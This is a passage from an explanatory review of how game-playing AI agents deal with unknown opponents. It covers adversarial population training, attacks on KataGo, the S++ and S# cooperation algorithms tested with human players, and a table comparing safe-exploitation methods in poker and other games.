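That protection took a lot of computing because each opponent trained for as long as the main agent. Training with a population of n opponents therefore takes n + 1 times as much computing as training the main agent alone. The defender used 81 times as much computing, which made the attacker need about twice as much. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the protected agents, whereas their results against self-play agents got worse with further training. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against the self-play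 agents was less stable, and some of those agents were hard to beat from the start.

The approach worked better in the other game, Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out by watching. Training against two opponents was enough for the main agent to do about as well against new adversaries as a self-play agent did against its usual partner, and larger populations brought no further improvement. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. If so, complex games would need more of them. In Go, KataGo was still vulnerable to new versions of the cyclic attack after nine rounds of training against successive adversaries.

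### An algorithm tested with both people and machines

In general-sum games, limiting losses isn't enough, because an overly cautious player may miss the benefits of cooperation. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, by Damer and Gini, extends restricted responses to these games, with one setting for confidence in the prediction and another for acceptable risk. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) instead looked for an algorithm that could build a good relationship with an unknown partner, human or machine.

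Researchers first compared 25 existing algorithms in a wide range of repeated two-player games. Tit-for-tat and similar rules did well in the prisoner's dilemma but not across the full set of games. Algorithms that minimise regret, the basis of the best poker programs, also did poorly. Only one algorithm, S++, ranked first or second on every measure.

S++ builds a set of strategies from the game's payoffs. Some propose a fair arrangement and punish a partner who breaks it, some demand the larger share, and one guarantees the best worst-case payoff. S++ keeps an aspiration level, which is the average payoff it currently aims for. It picks a strategy that could reach this level, follows it for several rounds, then moves the level toward what it earned. If it aimed for 80 points a round and earned 40, it might aim for 60 next. So when a partner resists exploitation, S++ tries a fairer strategy.

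S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but when it played four repeated games with people, the pairs reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with one another either. Crandall and colleagues then created S#, which adds messages chosen from a fixed list. S# announces its planned moves, and when its partner makes a proposal, it favours strategies that fit the proposal.

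In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# did better than either kind of pair. People often stopped cooperating or broke their promises, while S# usually did neither. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had been as loyal and honest.

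These results are unusual because the same algorithm did well with both kinds of partner without starting from a model of either. But the interface hid who the partner was, and many participants couldn't tell S# from a person. Other experiments have found that people often cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine, so S# might do worse if it had to identify itself. S++ also learned to accept a smaller share from an algorithm that always insisted on the larger one. Accepting was its best response, but a partner who knew it would accept could exploit it.

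### What each method needs in advance

The methods differ most in what a developer must have before play begins.

| Method | Needed in advance | Learned during play | Protection if the opponent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Nash response | A complete opponent model and a value of p | Nothing | A maximum expected loss in the game it solves |
| Data-biased response | Records of the opponent's play | Nothing | Cautious play where records are scarce |
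| Ganzfried and Sandholm's safe exploitation | An equilibrium and the game's value | Which mistakes the opponent has made | No expected loss over the match |
| Li and Huang's method | An equilibrium and a game small enough to check exactly | Clear differences from equilibrium | A maximum expected loss per hand |
| AlphaExploitem | Varied practice opponents | The opponent's habits | No guarantee |
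| Population-based training | A simulator and a lot of computing | Nothing | More work for an attacker, but no guarantee |
| S# | The payoffs of the game | How the partner responds | A switch to another strategy when earnings fall |

Restricted and data-biased responses suit a developer who has records of how people play and worries that some opponents will be machines. They require no information about those machines because they guard against the worst possible opponent. This can make them too cautious if the machines play well but don't try to exploit anyone. A developer who also had records of the machines' play could give up less profit by preparing for them specifically, but would then depend on those records staying accurate.

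Safe exploitation suits long matches between two players in a game with a known equilibrium. It needs no records, but it earns nothing extra until the opponent has made mistakes that reduce their winnings. AlphaExploitem can start to profit within a session of 100 hands because it has trained against similar players, but an opponent unlike them could mislead it.

Apart from Damer and Gini's method and S#, the methods that guarantee a payoff or resist attack apply to zero-sum games. In cooperative games, a developer usually needs information about the partner's conventions, which is why Diplodocus had to learn from human games. S# didn't need human games because the games it played had only a few sensible arrangements and it could propose one in words.
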